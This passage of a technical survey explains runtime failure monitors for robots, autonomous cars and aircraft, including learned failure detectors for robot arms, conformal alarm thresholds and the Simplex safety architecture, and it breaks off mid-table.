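The robot combines its monitors in a *behaviour tree*, a branching list of conditions and tasks that the software works through at regular intervals, typically once a second. When tasks compete, the tree runs the one with the highest priority. A nearly empty battery comes first and sends the robot to the surface. The lower priorities are sensor failures, nearby obstacles, the need to return home, the edge of the permitted area and the loss of the pipe the robot is following.

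A separate monitor checks whether the sonar images resemble the training data of the network that finds the pipe. If the monitor's reading rises, the robot slows to its minimum speed. If it rises further, the robot stops using the network's estimates of the pipe's position until the reading returns to normal. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a family of such monitors, some based on auto-encoders, evaluated on airport images and an underwater vehicle.

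Keeping the monitors separate lets the robot respond to each problem differently. It can change how it steers when a thruster is weak, and rely less on the sonar network when a sonar image is unfamiliar. If the software averaged the monitors' outputs into a single health score, a score of 0.5 could mean either problem.

The thruster branch handles uncertainty less conservatively than the sonar branch, because the software treats the robot as healthy when the monitor rejects a diagnosis.

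| Diagnosis | Monitor accepts it | Monitor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Thruster fault | Adjust or switch off thrusters | Carry on as normal |
| No fault | Carry on as normal | Carry on as normal |

This prevents a doubtful diagnosis from weakening a healthy thruster. But a fault unlike any in the training data, such as damage to two thrusters at once, may produce unfamiliar readings. The monitor would then correctly reject the diagnosis, and the robot would not respond to the fault. A third status, "unknown", could make the robot slow down, as it does when the sonar images look unfamiliar.

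In simulation, the robot failed to finish 27 of 60 missions with a damaged thruster when it ran without the complete system. The results tables for runs with the system show failures only among the six missions with severe damage to either rear thruster. On average, the robot adjusted its thrusters 2.4 seconds after the damage.

The improvement in path-keeping is smaller than the difference between the published averages. Stojcsics and colleagues give an average distance from the planned path of 5.75 metres without the system and 1.63 metres with it, but only the first figure includes the two kinds of damage that still caused failures with the system. Over all 20 kinds of damage, the average with the system is about 2 metres. The researchers did not run these missions with the diagnostic network alone, so the results do not show how much the trust monitor contributed.

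### A rule-based and a learned monitor in one car

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring design for autonomous cars from Clausthal University of Technology that gives each type of monitor its own fallback. A rule-based monitor compares the outputs of several perception networks, and a learned monitor looks for unfamiliar camera images. If one network disagrees with the majority, the car should ignore it. If the scene is unfamiliar, all the networks may be wrong, so the car should switch to conventional software that groups lidar points and classifies them by size and shape.

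The comparison covers only a zone around the car that grows with its speed and changes with its steering angle. This avoids alarms over distant objects that one sensor can detect and another cannot.

The researchers tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they attached a poster of a car to a box. The camera network classified it as a truck, but the lidar network did not classify it as a vehicle. The ID.3 made an emergency stop once the box was inside the zone. With only two networks there is no majority, so comparing their outputs could show that they disagreed but not which one to ignore.

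In the other test, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The learned monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception network with the recorded data, they repeated the test, and the network recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. From then on, the car's safety depended on its planning software to brake for a recognised pedestrian.

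Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately and did not test the switch to the conventional software. Their results show that each monitor can catch a hazard suited to it, but include no rates and no evidence about what happens when the two monitors disagree.

### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first usable guidance on machine learning in 2021. The NASA work was designed around that guidance, which an applicant would have to check against the agency's current text. He and Schumann list the objectives that apply to centreline tracking, two of which bear directly on runtime monitoring. The applicant should determine whether the evidence about how the network learned and how it can be explained is sufficient and, if it is not, add other means of reducing the risk. Under these two objectives, a monitor compensates for gaps in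 that evidence. As He and Schumann summarise them, the objectives set no minimum detection rate or lead time.

He and Schumann derived R2U2's rules in line with these two objectives. SYSAI helps with other objectives, such as recording the range of conditions the training data should cover. For instance, it showed that one training set lacked runs in which the aircraft enters from the middle of the runway.

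Under another objective, the applicant should provide "quantifiable generalization guarantees", meaning a demonstrated limit on how much worse the network will perform on new data. SYSAI's boundary is a statistical estimate from a simulator, so it does not provide such a guarantee for a real runway. The applicant should also assess the safety of the whole system, which would require the monitors' missing error rates. The Collins team's proof covers the logic that chooses between monitors, but not how often those monitors are wrong. On an aircraft, a learned monitor like the one on the BlueROV2 would need its own evidence, because it is also a neural network.

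The 2021 guidance also covers only what EASA calls Level 1 applications, which assist a person. ACT steers an aircraft with nobody on board.

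## Failure detectors for robot arms

Many recent robot arms use a vision-language-action model (VLA). This large neural network receives camera images, the arm's current position and an instruction such as "pick up the lid and place it on the pot". It outputs a short sequence of movements, called a *chunk*. The robot carries out the first few movements, takes new images and requests another chunk. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which can already relate pictures to text, and train it further on recordings of people operating robots.

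A VLA accepts instructions that its developers never tested, and it often fails to carry them out. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that VLAs succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at unfamiliar ones. These failures raise no error. In two of the paper's simulated examples, the gripper missed the object and the arm still made the placing movement. A fault counter would have stayed at zero, because the motors would have followed every command and each chunk could have arrived on time.

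In the studies in this section, a run counts as failed if the robot does not complete its task within a time limit. The monitor has to predict failure early enough for the robot to stop, back up or ask for help. The false alarm rate is the share of successful runs with at least one alarm, so a single alarm in a long run makes the whole run count as a false alarm.

### Learning from successful and failed runs

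SAFE is a monitor model that reads the VLA's internal features, the numbers in its last layer that the VLA converts into movements. When Gu and colleagues plotted these features for one VLA, failed runs from different tasks fell in the same region. In one run, the features entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. If different tasks produce similar features when they fail, a monitor could recognise failures in tasks it wasn't trained on.

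Building and using the monitor takes five steps:

1. Run the robot on several tasks and label each run as a success or a failure. Nobody has to mark when the failure began.
2. Record the VLA's features each time it produces a chunk, and combine them into one list of numbers *e*.
3. Train a small network of one or two layers to give high scores to failed runs and low scores to successful ones.
4. Use the scores of other successful runs to set a threshold for each moment of a run.
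5. In operation, stop the robot or call a person if the score exceeds the threshold for that moment.

In the simpler of two versions, the score at time *t* is a running total:

*s*(*t*) = Σ σ(*g*(*e*)), summed over all steps up to *t*,

where *g* is the small network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. If each step contributes 0.1, the score reaches 5 after 50 steps. If each contributes 0.8, it reaches 40. This is count-and-threshold with a learned error signal, but the old evidence never fades as it does in alpha-count, so an early wobble stays in the score until the run ends. The other version uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier features and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

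Labelling each run as a whole saves work, but it means training pushes the score up from the first step of a failed run, even if the robot made its first mistake much later. The monitor therefore learns to respond to signs that a run will fail as well as signs that it is failing.

The monitor adds less than a millisecond to each step, and training typically takes under a minute. Collecting the runs takes the most effort. The experiments on a physical arm used 780 runs, half of which were failures.

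### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE with three VLAs (OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST). In simulation, they recorded 50 runs of each of the ten long tasks in LIBERO-10. They also used four SimplerEnv tasks for each of two robots, with 100 runs per task. On a physical Franka arm, they used 13 tasks, from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth. They kept three LIBERO-10 tasks, one SimplerEnv task per robot and three Franka tasks out of training.

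LIBERO stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longer than successful ones. A monitor that only measured elapsed time could therefore separate failures from successes perfectly. To prevent this, the researchers cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one before comparing the scores.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve in per cent, where 50 is no better than chance. Some methods do not work with every VLA, so the simulation averages in the last two rows cover fewer tests.

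| Monitor | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, unfamiliar tasks | Physical arm, familiar tasks | Physical arm, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 81 | 78 | 87 | 64 |
| SAFE, recurrent | 82 | 77 | 77 | 59 |
| Distance to stored features | 81 | 74 | 80 | 60 |
| Learned novelty detector (logpZO) | 80 | 71 | 64 | 52 |
| Consistency of successive chunks | 74 | 74 | 45 | 38 |
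| VLA's own confidence | 56 | 62 | 54 | 49 |

The distance method in the third row stores the features of past runs and checks whether a new run's features are closer to those of the failures or the successes. It doesn't train a network, but it did nearly as well as SAFE, which suggests that most of the useful information is already in the VLA's features.

On unfamiliar tasks with the physical arm, SAFE's better version scored only 64. It led the distance methods by four points, but the standard deviation across the five ways of choosing which tasks to hold out was about six points. Gu and colleagues suspect that the physical tasks are too diverse for their failures to share a pattern. In a plot of those features, failures and successes were hard to tell apart.

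People also watched the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over, and SAFE often raised its alarm before then. With π₀-FAST in LIBERO, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step, when the arm had hardly moved. Those alarms probably reflect a difficult starting position or instruction rather than a mistake. They could be used to make a robot ask for help before it starts, but they don't show that the monitor would notice an object slipping from the gripper. Nobody intervened during the recorded runs, so the tests don't show how many tasks a person could have saved by taking over.

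### Conformal thresholds

A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. SelfOracle set its threshold by fitting a gamma distribution to scores from normal operation, so the threshold is accurate only if those scores follow that distribution. *Conformal prediction* avoids this assumption by using only the rank of each score.

Suppose engineers record 19 successful runs that they did not use for training, and want false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs. They note the highest score in each run, sort the 19 values from smallest to largest and use the 18th as the threshold. If the two largest values are 7.0 and 9.3, the threshold is 7.0.

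This works because a new successful run's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, provided the run comes from the same conditions as the others. The score exceeds the threshold only if it takes 19th or 20th place, a chance of 2 in 20, or 10%.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, give the general rule. For *M* calibration runs and a target false alarm rate δ, the threshold is the value with rank

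⌈(*M* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and δ = 0.1, this gives 20 × 0.9 = 18. With only eight runs it gives 9, and there is no ninth value, so eight runs are too few for a 10% target. The minimum is nine runs for 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. A robot that completes 60 tasks an hour would still have about six false alarms an hour at 10%, so a useful target may require many runs.

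The 10% false alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers might have recorded. If the runs in a particular set happen to have unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low. The true false alarm rate has about a 1 in 12 chance of being above 20% with 19 runs, but a negligible chance with 199.

A single threshold for the whole run has a drawback if scores normally rise over time, as SAFE's running total does. The threshold must be above the normal scores at the end of a run, so a high score near the beginning will not trigger an alarm. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that varies with time:

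threshold at time *t* = μ(*t*) + *k* · *w*(*t*).

Here μ(*t*) is the average score of some of the successful runs at time *t*, and *w*(*t*) determines how the margin changes during the run. For each remaining successful run, the engineers find the largest amount by which its score exceeds the average, measured in units of *w*(*t*). They rank these values to choose *k*. If the average score is 1 at step 10 and 8 at step 100, and the margin is 2 throughout, a score of 5 triggers an alarm at step 10, where the threshold is 3, but not at step 100, where it is 10.

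### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor will detect failures. Because the calibration uses only successful runs, a monitor that produced random scores would also satisfy the guarantee, though its detection rate would be as low as its false alarm rate. Engineers need failed runs to measure how many failures a monitor catches, even if they didn't need any to build it.

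The guarantee also applies only to runs under the same conditions as the calibration runs. Gu and colleagues set SAFE's thresholds on familiar tasks and then tested them on unfamiliar ones. The false alarm rate was close to the target in two of the five test settings and above it in the other three. None of the other monitors they tested met the target in all five settings either.

Even a change in how often the robot performs each task can break the guarantee. Suppose the calibration runs are split equally among ten tasks, seven easy ones with a false alarm rate of 1% each and three hard ones with a rate of 31% each. The average is 10%, which meets the target. If the robot then spends a day on the hard tasks, almost a third of its successful runs will trigger a false alarm. Calibrating each task separately would prevent this, but a 10% target would require at least nine successful runs of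 every task, and an owner who gives the robot a new instruction will have none for that task.

Calibrating a monitor on the same runs it was trained on can also weaken the guarantee. The monitor tends to give those runs lower scores, which makes the threshold too low. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that training and calibration runs should be separate, but they used the same runs for both because this worked well in their tests.

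### Requiring two abnormal scores

Failed runs can be costly and dangerous to collect, so several research groups have built monitors from successful runs alone. Such a monitor can look for unfamiliar camera images, but the monitored model may cope with these, as the tests of sign classifiers showed. FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain at the same time.

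It scores the observations with two networks that take as input the robot's own encoding of its camera images and position. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on successful runs to reproduce the first one's output. The outputs nearly match on familiar observations and usually differ on unfamiliar ones, so the difference between them is the score.

For the actions, the monitor has the robot's control network generate many alternative chunks from the same observation, between 30 and 256 in the tests. It divides the space around the arm into cells, counts how many chunks put the gripper in each cell at a given moment, and calculates the entropy:

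entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of chunks in a cell. The score is the sum over all moments in the chunk.

Entropy is better suited to failure detection than variance, because a task often has several good solutions. If half the action chunks take the gripper to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, the variance is large even though both routes are fine. The entropy is only 1 bit, however far apart the routes are. If the chunks are instead spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, the network has no clear plan. The variance may still be small, but the entropy is 3 bits.

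FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps. When Römer and colleagues used only the latest step, most successful runs triggered false alarms. When they added up the scores from all steps since the start, as SAFE does, the alarms came much later. They concluded that such totals identify failed runs mainly because those runs last longer.

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two physical ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. The tests included changes such as blocks of a different size or a rope that bent differently. The table compares alarms that require both scores to be high with alarms that require only one. Results are averaged over the five tasks and over target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a share of the maximum run length.

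| Scores required | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarm rate | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Conformal, varying with time | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both | Set separately for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either | Conformal, varying with time | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either | Set separately for each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

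Raising an alarm only when both scores signal a failure reduces false alarms, while raising one when either score does increases detections, as in vehicles that combine the outputs of several monitors. Alarms on either score also came much sooner, but many were probably early only because the monitor raised an alarm on nearly every run.

Römer and colleagues emphasise the third row, in which FIPER predicted 91% of failures although it required both scores to be high, but also raised a false alarm on about a third of successful runs. This type of threshold limits false alarms at each step rather than over the whole run, so the conformal guarantee does not cover it. If 5% of successful runs exceeded the threshold at each of ten steps, and the steps were independent, 40% of them would exceed it at least once. With the time-varying conformal threshold, FIPER detected 72% of failures with a false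 alarm rate of 16%.

Even that rate is about three times the average target of 5.5%. A likely reason is that 1,050 of the 1,500 simulated test runs and all 40 physical ones used altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. Each physical task also had only ten calibration runs, which under the ranking rule are enough for a target of 10% but too few for 9%.

The average over tasks also obscures a large difference between the simulated and physical tasks. Römer and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. In the third row's configuration, it was about 70% on the simulated tasks, which had hundreds of test runs each, and about 90% on the two physical tasks, which had 20 each. The overall figure of 78% weights each task equally, so it depends heavily on those 40 physical runs.

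The alarm rule also affects the guaranteed limit on false alarms. If each score has a false alarm rate of at most 10%, requiring both scores to raise an alarm keeps the combined rate within 10%, because two alarms at once are never more likely than one of them alone. If either score is enough, the combined rate can reach 20%. Keeping it within 10% would then mean calibrating each score for 5%, which takes at least 19 successful runs instead of nine.

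### Comparing successive plans

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, another monitor that needs no failed runs. It treats erratic movement and lack of progress as separate problems.

Sentinel's consistency check, STAC, detects erratic movement by using the overlap between successive chunks of planned movements. Suppose the robot plans a chunk of 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans 16 more. The last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same period. If the old plan goes to the left of an obstacle and the new one to the right, the arm may hit it. STAC generates many possible chunks at each step and measures how much their distribution over the shared period has changed since the previous step.

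A change of plan isn't always a mistake, though. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side eventually has to choose one, and its plans then change abruptly. Römer and colleagues found that STAC often raises a false alarm when this happens. Its balanced accuracy in their tests was 68%.

Generating many chunks also takes time, which matters more for a VLA than for a small network that performs a single task. On one graphics card, Gu and colleagues found that π₀ took 1.5 times as long to generate ten chunks as one, and π₀-FAST took 2.2 times as long. STAC's designers had used 256 chunks. A slow monitor can contribute to failures, because the arm acts on older images while waiting for it.

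*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a consistency check that needs only the chunks the robot already generates. The check divides the average difference between the gripper's positions in the old and new plans by the distance the gripper covers in the new plan. A difference of 1 centimetre gives a score of 0.5 if the gripper is moving 2 centimetres to insert a part, but only 0.02 if it is moving 50 centimetres across a table.

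The monitor then smooths the score so that a single change of plan does not trigger an alarm:

new value = 0.9 · old value + 0.1 · latest score.

If the plans start to disagree and the score stays at 1, the smoothed value is 0.1 after one new plan and passes 0.5 after seven. Seligmann and colleagues found this strong smoothing necessary for good detection, but it delays the alarm.

VLA-FAIL combines this check with a faster one that compares the VLA's internal features *f* with their average μ in the training data. It uses the squared *Mahalanobis distance*,

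(*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ),

where Σ describes how much the features normally vary, separately and together. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated one has a standard deviation of 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score for the first but only 0.25 for the second.

Many VLAs create a chunk by starting from random noise and gradually refining it, so the features would vary even if the camera image stayed the same. The monitor avoids this by always calculating the features from the same noise. Together, the two checks lengthened each step from 77 to 78 milliseconds for one VLA and from 136 to 139 for another.

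### Testing the two checks on physical tasks

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either check exceeds a constant conformal threshold. The threshold does not vary with time because some of the runs differed greatly in length. A robot that opens a drawer on the first attempt will be at a different stage of the task from one that needs three attempts, even after the same number of seconds.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the monitor on six physical tasks, such as stacking blocks and arranging cups, with about 80 runs for each combination of task and VLA. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all detection rates. A perfect monitor scores 1. The table averages their published results over the six tasks. The last two monitors generated 32 chunks per step and were too slow to run live, so the researchers ran them on recordings.

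| Monitor | X-VLA | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-FAIL, both checks | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Plan consistency only | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Feature distance only | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| FIPER's action entropy only | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.78 |

Seligmann and colleagues argue that only the combination of the plan-consistency check and the feature check performs well on nearly all tasks. On average, though, plan consistency alone did as well as the combination with X-VLA and better with π₀.₅. The combination helped on particular tasks, such as the drawer task with X-VLA, where it scored 0.91, compared with 0.83 for plan consistency alone. The feature check tends to catch robots that keep repeating a failed attempt, which the plan-consistency check can miss because their plans may be perfectly consistent.

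The combination can also detect failures sooner. In simulation with X-VLA, its penalised detection time, which counts a missed failure as a full run, was 0.18, compared with 0.27 for plan consistency alone (lower is better). With π₀.₅ there was practically no difference.

The feature check's score can vary widely with the starting noise, which the averages do not show. On a kitchen task with π₀.₅, it scored 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.82 over three repetitions that each used different starting noise. The designer has to choose one noise sample for the monitor, so it would be sensible to try several before deploying the robot.

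VLA-FAIL needs the data developers last used to train the VLA, which a customer who buys a finished VLA may not have. Processing that data took about an hour for one task. The consistency check also requires overlapping plans, so it would not work on a robot that completes each chunk before planning the next.

### Asking a vision-language model about progress

A robot can fail while its features look normal and its plans agree with each other. Seligmann and colleagues give as examples a robot that confidently stops too early and one that ignores its instruction. If someone asks for the red cup and the arm smoothly picks up the blue one, a consistency check won't detect the mistake.

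Sentinel covers some of these cases with a vision-language model. It gives the model a video of the run so far and a description of the task, and prompts it to assess whether the robot is making progress. The model can detect an arm that has stalled or drifted from its task, and needs no examples of failures at that task.

Vision-language models are slow to respond, and Römer and colleagues left them out of their comparison because these models detect errors only after the fact. Agia's division of the problem takes account of this by using the vision-language model for stalls and the consistency check for erratic movements. A delay of several seconds is acceptable when an arm has stalled in front of a drawer, but not when it is swinging towards a person at half a metre per second.

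According to Agia, the two parts running in parallel detected more than 97% of the failures in tests on simulated and physical robots running *diffusion policies*, networks that generate movements by gradually removing noise. This figure is hard to compare with FIPER's 91%, because the tasks and kinds of failure differ, and because a monitor that accepts an alarm from either part can detect more failures but also raise more false alarms.

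Researchers also disagree about how far to trust an untuned vision-language model as a judge. Agia cites one group that fine-tuned such a model on about 100,000 labelled runs to recognise whether a robot had succeeded, and another that needed fine-tuning to get reliable estimates of progress. Sentinel's model is not fine-tuned. A designer should therefore measure the model's false alarm rate on successful runs of the actual task, including slow ones, since a robot carefully unfolding a cloth may look much like one that is stuck.

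## When a model and its monitor fail together

Suppose a driving model mishandles 1% of the hazards it meets, and its monitor misses 10% of all hazards. If the two fail independently, 0.1% of hazards get past both. But the monitor only matters for the hazards the model mishandles, and those may be unusually difficult. If the monitor misses 60% of them, 0.6% of hazards get past both, six times as many.

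Testing the monitor on hazards in general would not reveal the difference. A monitor that misses 60% of the hazards the model mishandles and 9.5% of the rest still misses 10% overall. The figure that matters is

share of hazards that pass both = share the model mishandles × share of those that the monitor misses.

Measuring the last term takes a collection of hazards that this particular model has mishandled.

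A model and its monitor can share a weakness because they rely on the same dirty lens or have the same gap in their training data. A monitor that reads the model's internal features, as some failure detectors for robot arms do, cannot find an object that left no trace in those features. Designers can also build the same wrong assumption into both, such as that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. Even without these links, some hazards are hard for every system because they leave so little time to respond.

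### A safer controller in a less safe car

Testing a model and its monitor separately takes far less driving than testing them together. If a model causes one dangerous situation in 10,000 km and the monitor fails in one of every 1,000 such situations, multiplying the rates gives one crash in 10 million km. Demonstrating that rate directly with 95% confidence would take about 30 million km without a crash. Developers who often retrain their model would also like to keep the monitor's old test result and measure only the new model.

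Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this shortcut in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive by reinforcement learning (trial and error) and saved five versions of this controller as training progressed. The monitor uses no machine learning and has a lidar, which the controller does not use. It tracks objects between successive scans, estimates their relative speed and brakes if the car comes too close to stop safely.

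Each version drove the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The researchers then measured how many crashes the monitor could prevent:

1. Drive without the monitor until the car crashes or arrives, and record every action.
2. Replay the same actions with the monitor running but unable to brake, and count its alarms as false.
3. Two seconds before the recorded crash, allow the monitor to brake.
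4. Count the crash as prevented if the car now avoids it.

Without the replay, an early false alarm could slow the car so that it never met the hazard. The share of crashes prevented is the monitor's *coverage*. Coverage is stricter than a detection rate because it excludes alarms too late to prevent the crash. The table averages the published results over the four levels of traffic.

| Controller version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
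|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.174 |

Version 5 crashed 31% less often than version 2 without the monitor but 13% more often with it, and with the monitor it did worse at every level of traffic. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured with version 2 still applied would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km for version 5, 39% too low.

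Between versions 2 and 5, the rate of crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.45 to 0.24 per km, while the rate of crashes it could not prevent rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. The extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor was already preventing. Lower coverage is not harmful in itself, because the car becomes less safe only if the new controller causes more crashes that the monitor cannot prevent.

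The false alarm rate also depended on the controller. With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, it rose from 0.4% of frames for version 1 to 0.8% for version 5. At ten frames a second, that is an increase from 144 to 288 false alarms an hour.

### What the experiment supports

Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that this effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their best controller still crashed once every 2.4 km on average, and the five versions came from a single course of training. The monitor could brake only when a crash was two seconds away, so it could not cause a crash itself, as it might on a real road.

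Chance would be very unlikely to produce the 17-percentage-point fall in coverage, even if only 500 trips per version had ended in a crash. The 13% rise in crashes is less certain, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

This rules out the shortcut as a safety argument, because developers cannot assume that coverage stays the same when the model changes. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) gives another example of retraining that changes where failures occur. After a vision-based aircraft controller was retrained on its known failures, it failed much less often on the runway used for training. On a different runway, it did better than the old version in some conditions and worse in others.

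Developers therefore have to test the monitor again on the new version's failures, which become harder to collect as the model improves. Collecting 100 failures would take about 240 km of driving with version 5 of the simulated controller, and a million km with a model that fails once in 10,000 km.

### The Simplex architecture

Another approach is to design the monitor so that its guarantee holds whatever mistakes the model makes. The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a way to do this, the Simplex architecture, and described it in a 2001 paper entitled "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has four parts:

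- a complex component, such as a neural network, that performs well but that nobody can fully verify
- a simple fallback that engineers can verify
- a monitor that checks what the complex component is about to do
- a switching rule that determines when the fallback takes over.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. The system first runs a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify. This program may rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or delete any. A short check then tests whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, so engineers can replace the fast program without repeating the proof.

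A steering command is harder to check, because the correct command is usually unknown. Sha instead checks the command's consequences, using a monitor that accepts any command that leaves the machine in a state from which the fallback can recover. For example, a car moving at 20 metres a second needs 40 metres to stop if its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. When a stationary obstacle is 45 metres ahead, the learned controller may carry on, because 43 metres will remain at the next check. At 41 metres the fallback has to brake immediately, because only 39 metres would remain at the next check.

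The Boeing 777 uses a similar principle. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

### Perception Simplex

In the braking example, the monitor has to know that the obstacle is there. If it gets its list of obstacles from the neural network, it will miss the same ones. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, therefore give the monitor its own obstacle detector. The ordinary driving software, which in their tests was Baidu's Apollo, forms the *mission layer*. A separate *safety layer* processes lidar data with a conventional algorithm:

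1. Take the lidar points in one vertical column, starting with the lowest beam.
2. Calculate the slope of the line from each point to the next.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, mark the point as part of an obstacle. The slope is about 0 degrees along a flat road and 90 degrees up the back of a van.
4. Brake if the mission layer's list omits an obstacle that the car might hit before it could stop.

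The safety layer does not classify objects, since a car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. This keeps the algorithm simple enough to analyse mathematically. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) derives the conditions under which it always detects an obstacle, which take the approximate form

height ≥ *k* · distance + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and its settings. The required height grows with distance because the beams spread apart. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the condition to an air taxi.

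Once engineers know how far away the safety layer can reliably detect an obstacle, they can calculate the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*,

where *a* is the deceleration, *L* the computing delay and *D* the distance available for stopping. For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues obtained 17.7 metres a second, or 64 km/h. That implies a stopping distance of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The assumed delay is too short, because the safety layer's two stages took up to 38 and 10 milliseconds in the tests. Using their sum lowers the limit slightly, to 17.4 metres a second.

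The researchers ran 2,400 simulations with different starting speeds and distances, and deleted the obstacle from the mission layer's output in a third of them. When the car started below the speed limit, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked from the start. When it started above the limit, it collided more often than that car.

The researchers also tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison listed 163 as missed. After inspecting these, they attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to the algorithm splitting a vehicle into two boxes, so they counted no real misses. But many of the 7,565 were the same objects in successive frames, so the number of independent tests was much smaller.

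The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that group points and filter out noise. It also assumes that the lidar's beams return, which smoke, fog and very reflective or absorbent surfaces can prevent. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In dense fog, the simulated lidar would reach only 1 metre, but its lowest beam hits the road 3.9 metres ahead, so the guarantee would not apply at any speed.

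The safety layer also reacts only to obstacles missing from the mission layer's list. In Tempe, Uber's software had detected the woman but predicted her path wrongly, so a safety layer with this rule would probably not have made the car brake.

### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex can stop a car unnecessarily. Its safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane. Braking is also its only response, and the Cruise crash showed how much the choice of fallback matters. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two layers exchange information to reduce unnecessary stops.

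If the learned software proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the constraint the action would break, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan only if it passes the safety check; otherwise, it brakes. This exchange does not weaken the guarantee, because the safety layer checks every plan.

Information also flows the other way. The safety layer uses the lane boundaries that the neural network has detected. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores obstacles farther to the side. Certification standards normally prohibit a safety layer from using unverified outputs like these, so the paper derives rules for when it may do so:

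- The safety layer may use a function that neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection is the paper's example.
- It may not use a function that feeds into the obstacle detector, such as a shared processing step, because one fault there could make both layers miss the same obstacle.
- The analysis excludes functions that depend on the obstacle detector, because using them would create a feedback loop.

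With these restrictions, a fault in the learned obstacle detector alone cannot cause a collision, provided that all sensors work, the lane boundaries are correct, obstacles are stationary or moving away, and the safety check never accepts an unsafe action. The car must also start in a state from which it can stop safely and stay below its safe speed.

The paper argues that the last assumption introduces no new kind of failure, since a car with wrong lane boundaries is unsafe anyway. But its formulas show an added risk if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the lane error directly causes an unsafe action, *f*₂ the probability that the missed obstacle causes one if the safety layer does not intervene, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The last column uses invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for these probabilities,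 respectively.

| Design | Probability of an unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 20% |
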